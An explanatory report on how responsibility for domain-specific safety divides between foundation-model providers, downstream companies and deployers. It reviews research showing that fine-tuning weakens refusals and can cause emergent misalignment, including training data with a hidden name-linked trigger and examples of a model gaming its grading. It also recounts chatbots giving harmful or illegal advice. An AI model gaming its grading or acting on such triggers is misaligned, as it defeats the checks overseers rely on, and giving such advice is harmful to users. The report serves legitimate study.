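# Who is responsible for domain-specific safety when a company adds knowledge to a foundation model

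## What does it mean to add knowledge to a foundation model, and who is involved?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A hospital, bank or law firm often uses such a model through another company's product. That company has taken a general model and added knowledge of a field, such as drug tables, case law or a lender's rules. The model provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. The downstream company is the one that adds the knowledge and then sells or runs the result. When the product gives a harmful answer, both companies have contributed to it, and so has the organisation that put the product to use. How law and contracts divide the responsibility depends partly on technical details, such as whose computers hold the model and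 who can read its logs.

### How a model answers a question

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns by guessing hidden words in ordinary text, or by guessing the next word from the ones before. Training software then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers (usually billions) that determine its output. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct words.

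The model uses the same skill to answer a question. Software feeds in the question as tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights don't change, and the model doesn't look anything up. Its knowledge therefore ends where its training data ends, as *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out. Knowledge stored this way is also expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, according to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026). If a plain model gives a drug dose, for example, it is hard to tell which page the dose came from.

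### Three ways to change the answer

Suppose a small software company sells hospitals a dosing assistant. The company connects a general model to each hospital's formulary (its list of approved drugs, with doses and restrictions) and trains the model further on pharmacists' notes. A doctor asks the assistant how much methotrexate a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should take. Patients take methotrexate once a week for arthritis, and taking the weekly dose every day can kill them. But some cancer treatments call for daily doses over several days, so one formulary can contain both schedules.

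The easiest addition is a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company's software places before every question. It might tell the model to answer only from the formulary, to state how often the patient should take the drug, and to refer the doctor to a pharmacist if the formulary has no answer. The model processes these instructions as more tokens, which make some answers more likely without changing the weights, so they don't guarantee any particular answer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) still counts prompting as a modification of the model because it can change what the model does.

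Retrieval brings in the facts. It means fetching passages from a document collection, the corpus, and placing them in the model's input before it answers. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the process into indexing, retrieval and generation:

1. Before anyone asks anything, indexing software cuts the formulary into passages. It typically turns each one into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
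2. When the doctor's question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the closest passages. (Older methods match words instead, and some products do both.)
3. The software pastes those passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from the lot.

According to *RAGSmith* (2025), the researchers who coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" trained the retriever and the model together. A company can also leave the model unchanged and point the retriever at a new corpus, so a hospital that changes a dose only has to edit a document. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for business products that answer questions about documents the vendor did not train on. It also notes that if the retriever fetches the wrong passage, the model will quote that passage accurately. The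 dosing assistant could then give the cancer schedule for a patient with arthritis.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights. The company can continue the word-guessing exercise on specialist text, or it can supply questions paired with good answers, which is how it would probably use the pharmacists' notes. It is less clear whether the model learns facts this way. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* warns that training on such pairs mixes up learning new knowledge with learning what an answer should look like, and the 2025 survey reports that retrieval has consistently beaten fine-tuning for both old and new knowledge. So the formulary probably supplies most of the numbers in the dosing assistant's answers, while the notes shape their style, including the abbreviations, the order of the items, and when to add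 a warning. The model may still learn some facts from the notes, and if it learns an outdated dose, nobody can remove it by editing a document.

Fine-tuning used to be too expensive for a small company. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The company then trains 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W contains. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* reports a typical reduction of a hundred to a thousand times, with a small loss of quality.

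### Who holds the weights, the corpus and the logs

A company building the same dosing assistant can have nearly full control or rather little, depending on how it accesses the model.

| Route | Weights | Added material | Logs of questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or retrieval through the model provider's interface | Model provider | Downstream company, plus the model provider if the company stores files there | Downstream company and, by default, the model provider |
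| Fine-tuning through the model provider's interface | Model provider, including the altered version | Both, since the company uploads its training examples | Downstream company and, by default, the model provider |
| Model rented from a cloud host | Cloud host | Downstream company, often on the host's machines | Downstream company and, for some models, the cloud host |
| Downloaded model on the company's own machines | Downstream company | Downstream company | Downstream company |

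Fine-tuning through an interface is the least intuitive of these, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps. The customer writes a file of at least ten example prompts with the answers it wants (OpenAI suggests starting with fifty), uploads it and chooses a base model. OpenAI adjusts the model's weights, which takes minutes or hours, and returns an identifier that the customer includes in later requests. The customer can use and test its new model but cannot inspect the weights or run the model elsewhere.

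The company also cannot decide how long the model lasts. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a fine-tuned model runs until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service altogether. It closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026, then on 2 July to customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers cannot start new training. A company that began building the dosing assistant today would have to fine-tune elsewhere.

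After an injury, logs are the best evidence of which passage the model received. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to catch abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Since retrieval adds passages to the prompt, the logs can also contain the formulary text. OpenAI approves some customers for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of those logs. Those customers are then responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

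When a company uses a model through a cloud host, the firm that knows most about the model may see nothing of what the dosing assistant tells doctors. Amazon's Bedrock service rents out models from many providers, and AWS's *Data retention* states that the model provider does not receive customers' prompts or outputs. For three recent Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), Amazon keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them. Anthropic requires this human review, but Amazon carries it out. Microsoft's documentation from January 2025 similarly states that Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment and that its service does not interact with any service OpenAI operates.

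A software company that downloads a model holds all of it, including the weights. Williams and colleagues observe that this lets the company modify the model more deeply and leaves the model provider less able to oversee the changes. They add that the company may also be better able to find and fix the risks it has created than one that fine-tuned a model through an interface.

### The chain of parties, and two meanings of "deployer"

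For the dosing assistant, the chain goes from the model provider to the cloud host that runs the model, then to the software company, the hospital and finally the patient. Other chains can be longer. Williams and colleagues also list data suppliers, sites that distribute models and app stores, and they note that one firm can fill several of these roles. The number of customers can also grow quickly. Over 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for OpenAI models in early 2023, and over 18,000 did by the end of that year, which is too many for any model provider to know the professional rules of each.

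*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party knows. The model's developer knows its limitations and known failures but not how customers will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape it for the setting where harm occurs. The organisation using the product understands that setting best but may know nothing of weaknesses introduced earlier in the supply chain. Companies could in principle pass information down the chain, but they withhold it for commercial reasons, and sometimes the party that created a risk has not noticed it.

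Reed and colleagues call the adapting firm the "deployer", and Wang and colleagues likewise describe a deployer who fine-tunes a system and then deploys it. This matches ordinary software usage, where deploying a program means getting it running for its users. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the word for a different party, in this case the hospital. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, called this party the "user". The software company is a "provider" under the Act, because it develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act also uses "provider" for the company that trained the underlying model, so it helps to call the software company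 the system provider. Reed and colleagues find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and keep their own. From here on, "deployer" has only the Act's meaning.

The EU's AI Act already applies in part, was amended in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The amendment left both definitions unchanged, judging by the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The Act's term for the patient is "affected person", which Article 2 uses but Article 3 does not define.

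An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a hospital builds its own dosing assistant and puts it into service under its own name. The definition of a provider also covers a hospital that "has" a system developed by a contractor, though *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that it is unclear how much control the hospital must have over the contractor's work. Under separate rules, a company can also become a provider because of what it does to a system already on the market.

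### Domain-specific safety

Domain-specific safety is freedom from harms that people can recognise only with knowledge of the field. For example, the sentence "Take 15 mg of methotrexate every day" is polite and mentions no forbidden subject, but whether it is dangerous depends on what the patient is being treated for. By contrast, a layperson can see what is wrong with a model that helps someone acquire chemical weapons, and model providers train their models to refuse requests like that.

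Wang and colleagues argue that testing a foundation model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal such harms, because they arise from the combination of model and setting. In the methotrexate case, the general model alone might well answer correctly that arthritis patients take the drug weekly. The instruction to answer only from the formulary is sensible, and the formulary is accurate. But after a retrieval error, that instruction may stop the model from giving the correct answer. Results also vary between hospitals because each has its own formulary, so a clean test at one is only limited evidence about the next. Testing the model alone is still useful. A model that regularly misreads dose tables will do so in every hospital, and its provider is in a good position to find out.

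### Four senses of "responsible"

If the patient takes methotrexate daily on the assistant's advice and suffers serious harm, "Who is responsible?" could mean at least four things, and the responsible party may be different for each.

Asking who is responsible could mean asking who should have tested for this. That depends on who had the pharmacists, the formulary and access to the assembled product. Reed and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. In this chain, the software company controls the retriever, while the hospital knows its own formulary and patients.

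A regulator would ask who had a legal duty, for instance to assess risks, keep records or report the incident. Statutes usually assign these duties by role, and a company can breach them even if no one is harmed. The roles differ between laws, so the same software company may be a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under medical device law.

The companies' own lawyers would look at who bears the loss under contract. The model provider's terms may limit what the provider will pay, or require the software company to cover claims against the provider. The hospital may have negotiated a similar promise from the software company to cover claims against the hospital.

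Liability law decides who must compensate the patient, who has signed none of those contracts. A promise between two companies does not normally take away the patient's claim. It only settles which company bears the cost, and only if the company that made the promise can pay. If the small software company goes bankrupt over the claim, a hospital that has paid the patient may never get its money back.

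## Does adding knowledge make a model less safe?

Adding knowledge often makes a model less safe, but the effect varies so much between models that a company can't predict it for its own product. Most experiments measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests after it has been trained further or connected to documents. Fewer measure whether specialist products answer ordinary questions correctly. Correct answers matter more for the dosing assistant, since a model shouldn't refuse a doctor's question about methotrexate.

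### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's training to refuse dangerous requests still works after a well-meaning customer fine-tunes the model. They collected 330 harmful instructions covering uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Then they fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless collection, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models.

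Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or practice at being helpful may work against refusing. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something like partial forgetting in a medical version of Llama-2. They computed a "refusal direction" by averaging the model's internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. In the medical version, harmful and harmless prompts lay closer together along this direction, and the layer they studied produced a signal about a quarter weaker. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers passing on less of the signal, rather than from the layer's own weights. This suggests that the medical training had weakened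 the refusal mechanism without destroying it.

Most later tests also found that specialist models were less safe. *SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 models fine-tuned in fields including medicine and law with their originals, and 15 of them refused less. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on harmless medical questions was enough to weaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical conversations, compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with medical versions of the same models. The safety score fell at both sizes, from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. In *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety test for finance, medicine and law, several specialist models scored lowest, but this is weaker evidence because their originals may have been less safe to begin with.

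The main contrary evidence comes from Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They gave 270 unethical instructions, such as giving a patient medication labelled for someone else, to models controlling a simulated hospital robot, and compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The medical model committed fewer violations in seven of the 14 pairs. The average difference, 3.4 percentage points in favour of the medical models, was well within chance. Results varied by developer. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe did worse. Part of the explanation may be that many of these models seldom refused to begin with, so medical training had little room to make them less safe. The study's 17 Llama-based models committed violations in 81% of cases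 on average.

Specialist training can also change how well a model handles questions it ought to answer. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 10–13% after training for healthcare or finance. TinyLlama's hardly changed, and Llama 3.2 1B's improved slightly after legal or financial training. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a medical version of it on 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. The medical version made biased judgments in 13 pairs, compared with 6 for the original. Forty pairs are too few to rule out chance, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

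### Wrong training answers can affect unrelated subjects

If the pharmacists' notes contain mistakes, the dosing assistant may learn a wrong dose. Training on one narrow subject can also make a model behave badly on many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and found more misalignment after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

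*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from weakened refusals. A model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas a misaligned model may give harmful advice to someone who didn't ask for it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, the model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. It is still unclear why such narrow training has such broad effects.

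Those training sets consisted of bad advice, whereas most of a real company's data would be right. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat, and five showed almost no broad misalignment. The exception was Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, at 18%. So a few errors in the pharmacists' notes probably won't corrupt the dosing assistant's general behaviour, although they could still teach it a wrong dose.

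Adding clean data can also make a model less safe. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the mechanism with a harmless trait in *Homeopathic Learning*. They made training examples that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, linked to the user name Michael. A model trained only on those examples never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. In another experiment, which used examples of a model gaming its grading, adding clean data raised misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only under the special system prompt that had accompanied those examples. A test with an ordinary prompt would have missed the increase.

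Their statistical explanation is that when every example contains both the task and the name, training can't separate the two, and the model tends to connect German with the task, so it doesn't use German elsewhere. Clean examples contain the task without German, so adding them leads the model to connect German with the name instead, and a name can turn up in any conversation. Unrelated data weakened the effect, which fits the results with ordinary chat in *Activation Oracles*. Training data that a company buys can therefore pass every test by itself and still cause trouble once the company mixes it with similar data of its own.

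### Preserving and repairing safety

Companies can limit the damage from fine-tuning in several ways. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) did better with continual learning, a family of methods for teaching a network new things without erasing old ones. These methods preserved safety in three models, but the tasks were arithmetic, sentiment and code, not medicine, law or finance. The method in *RefusalGuard* kept more refusals during medical training, but performance on the medical task was slightly lower.

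Chhabra and colleagues repair a model after fine-tuning, without training it again. They take the refusal direction r from the original model and edit the fine-tuned model's weights so that a layer's output h becomes h + βr. The multiplier β is large when the input resembles harmful prompts and close to zero otherwise, so ordinary questions should be almost unaffected. A publicly available finance version of Google's Gemma 2 complied with 71.8% of unsafe financial prompts before the repair and 7.0% after it. Its score on a test of financial knowledge fell from 68.0 to 66.7. For a finance version of Llama-2, compliance fell only slightly, from 8.5% to 7.0%. These figures compare the fine-tuned models before and after repair, so they don't show how much of the 71.8% came from fine-tuning. The repair requires access to the weights, which a company has only if it runs a downloaded model.

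Small differences between any of these scores deserve little trust. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) adds that fine-tuned models sometimes reply to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges grade unreliably, and that the choice of test or judge can change the conclusion. The overall finding of weaker refusals is more persuasive because so many studies reached it with different methods. Most of them used small open models, but companies will increasingly fine-tune such models as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

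### Safe documents can draw out an unsafe answer

Retrieval can make a model less safe even though it doesn't change the weights. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation), An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Wikipedia contains some dangerous material, but automated judges rated about 95% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs safe, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when given only those sets.

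An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless facts harmfully, such as turning a document about police tracking cars with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous information from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse questions asked on their own, but doesn't cover questions that come with sources, which look like requests to summarise. Once the model starts answering, they think, it draws on its training as well as the documents. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it less safe. The problem isn't inevitable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when it was given safe documents.

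In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran a more controlled version with five open models. They chose the documents themselves and asked 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models were most harmful when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were roughly at or below their usual level, Phi was slightly above it, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful. Random documents made every model safer, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information.

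This suggests that safe documents cause trouble in fewer models than the earlier study implied, though the two studies used different models and documents. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained part of an answer. But the effect is real, as Qwen's responses show. It refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given on-topic documents, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied one itself.

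The same ability to use documents also makes retrieval useful. The five models answered under 10% of harmless questions correctly without documents, and between 82% and 92% when given the right document.

### Irrelevant, conflicting and misread sources

Indira Saravanan and Fraser left specialist medical and legal advice out of their test because what counts as harmful in those fields depends heavily on context. For the dosing assistant, a wrong answer to an innocent question is the more likely danger. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 medical questions, with and without retrieval. The retriever fetched 16 passages per question from sources such as research papers, guidelines and textbooks. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and together they covered a third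 of the facts that a correct answer needed. The models also selected passages poorly. GPT-4o, for example, used about half of the relevant passages, and most of the passages it used were irrelevant. Answers with retrieval were up to 6% less factual and up to 5% less complete than those without it.

Those results come from a standard setup, which Kim and colleagues improved a good deal by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the questions before searching. On one set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 12% and GPT-4o gained 3.4%. A company that has added a standard retriever may therefore have made its product worse than the plain model, and may be able to fix that without changing the model.

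Better search doesn't help when the relevant sources disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) gives the example of ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), on which authoritative guidelines contradict each other. A standard retriever returns the passage closest to the question without checking whether another guideline recommends something else, so the doctor may see a single confident answer. Similarly, if a hospital uploads a new formulary but forgets to delete the old one, the old dose table may match the question as well as the new one. *ARCagent* says medical fine-tuning doesn't solve this either, because it assumes that medical knowledge is fixed and consistent.

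Some of the best measurements of finished commercial products come from law. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters after legal vendors had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone. Many legal errors are subtler than an invented case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) highlights claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them, an error that a lawyer will miss by checking only that the case exists.

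In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, another Stanford team (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools from the same vendors on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law.

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of true "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool built for statutes | 83% | 87% |

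Both commercial tools did worse than a standard retrieval system from earlier research. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, sometimes citing unrelated sections of the law, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it was supposed to find. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the team had to give it a shorter version of the background information the other tools received. STARA keeps the structure of each legal code and attaches definitions and cross-references to a provision before a model processes it. It still missed some provisions and misinterpreted others, for example by confusing two related legal concepts.

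When the team checked STARA's apparent mistakes, many were laws that government lawyers had left out of the official answers. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The team, some of whose members had helped develop STARA, didn't correct the vendors' scores, so the 92% isn't comparable with them. The 2026 tasks were also different from those in 2024, so the results don't show that the commercial tools have got worse.

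### General safety filters miss specialist harms

Many companies also run a safety filter, a separate model that labels questions or answers as safe or unsafe. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, 2025) tested four general filters on about 10,400 questions and 7,300 answers from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make financial systems misbehave. With their default settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe questions and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe answers. When the researchers added descriptions of the financial risks to the filters' instructions, the most sensitive filter, Google's ShieldGemma, caught 35% of the unsafe questions, but it also flagged 32.8% of ordinary business questions, which would make it unusable.

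Nearly all the filters Bloomberg tested failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market. A layperson would see nothing wrong with the question, but a financial firm that answers it may be giving investment advice, which is subject to strict rules. Newer filters may do better, but the result still casts doubt on some of the safety figures above, because researchers often use such filters to grade answers. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which is from the same family as two of the filters Bloomberg tested, so their figures probably miss many specialist harms.

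### Model, addition or combination

These experiments identify causes by changing one part of a product and leaving the rest alone. The same method can trace a failure to its source. If the model fails without any added knowledge, the failure comes from the model. If experts can find the fault by checking the documents, the training data or the retriever, it comes from what the company added. If the model and the additions both pass these checks but the finished product still fails, the failure comes from the combination.

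| Failure | Model by itself | Addition by itself | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads dose tables in any document | Fails | Passes | Model |
| The formulary contains an outdated dose | Passes | Fails | Addition |
| The training notes contain wrong advice | Passes | Fails | Addition |
| The retriever fetches irrelevant passages | Passes | Fails | Addition |
| Harmless training weakens refusals | Passes | Passes | Combination |
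| Safe documents draw out a harmful answer | Passes | Passes | Combination |

A model that is less safe than others usually remains so after a company adds knowledge to it. An and colleagues found that the models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and many of the same questions drew unsafe answers with and without retrieved documents. The downstream company still has some influence over safety because it chooses the model. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital test, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones, and newer models tended to do better.

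Most wrong answers to ordinary questions seem to come from the added knowledge. Kim and colleagues got better answers from the same models by changing only what the retriever searched for and which passages it passed to the model. The downstream company usually controls those choices, and the model provider may never see them.

Failures that come from combining a model with documents are the hardest to foresee, because inspecting either one alone doesn't reveal them. They can also appear when a company keeps the same documents but switches models, as it must when the provider retires the old one. On-topic documents made Qwen more harmful but left Llama about as harmful as usual, so a corpus that is safe with one model may not be safe with its replacement.

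Some failures have more than one cause. The methotrexate error required both a bad retrieval and the instruction to answer only from the formulary. Fixing either one might have protected the patient, and the software company controls both.

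## What went wrong in documented cases?

After an incident, usually only the companies involved can run a controlled test to determine whether the fault was in the model or in the added knowledge, and they rarely publish what they find. The public record tends to show only what the user saw and who apologised, so outsiders have to infer the cause.

The fault can lie in four places. The corpus may contain wrong or outdated information. The downstream company may have done a poor job of adaptation, which covers whatever it built around the model, such as instructions, the retriever and any checks on answers. The base model, meaning the foundation model before adaptation, may be unreliable or unsuitable for the job. The organisation using the product may fail to supervise how people use it. In the seven cases below, poor adaptation is the most common explanation, and a bad corpus is not clearly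 to blame in any of them.

### Correct documents, wrong answers

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot answered that passengers could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline's policy ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and spent months trying to get the difference back. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the parties could not agree on a refund.

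Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had shown each required element: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

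Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

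Nobody told the tribunal how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a foundation model. It may have picked from prewritten answers, in which case the fault was in the airline's own text. No supplier took part, so the decision gives no guidance on how an airline and its supplier should share a loss. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. But the reasoning did not depend on the technology, so another tribunal could easily apply it to a product built on a foundation model.

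A few weeks after the ruling, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case while promoting the city's MyCity chatbot at a panel discussion. "That can't happen to government," he said, in a recording that the news site The City (2024) obtained. New York had launched the chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules, and had promised information from more than 2,000 city web pages. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and a contractor, Nuvalence, worked on it with Kim's department.

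Later that month, reporters from The Markup and The City found that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the chatbot also suggested an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it told customers.

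These reports describe no testing before launch. Mayor Eric Adams defended letting users find the faults as the normal way to develop technology, and left the chatbot online. After the city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, the chatbot told a reporter that it was suitable for professional business advice. Microsoft said it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". Microsoft's statement suggests that the retriever was missing the right pages or the model was not using them. Either would be a fault in the adaptation, although the city's pages may also have left out some rules.

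In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed scrapping it to save money, and by 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani put its cost at around half a million dollars, though building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The chatbot was part of an overhaul of the city's digital services on which the city had spent $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the overhaul and its contractors poorly, which fits the chatbot's history but does not explain its wrong answers.

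A German court considered a similar failure in a product whose maker also trains the model. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this, much as Rivers had rejected the argument that Moffatt should have double-checked, and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The ruling may be overturned, since Google planned to appeal (Texas Guardian, *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*).

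### Untested changes and unchecked answers

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist, helped lead the team that built Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit. The team thought AI was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders, so the version it studied could only give prewritten answers. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa as a free service, added a feature that could generate new answers. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused.

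In May 2023, while NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting its chatbot, Tessa, Sharon Maxwell asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Maxwell was a consultant in the eating disorder field and had struggled with an eating disorder for years. Tessa's advice included losing one to two pounds a week and keeping a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Maxwell pointed out that this might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss worsens an eating disorder. A general safety filter would probably have missed this advice, just as the filters Bloomberg tested missed requests for investment advice. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

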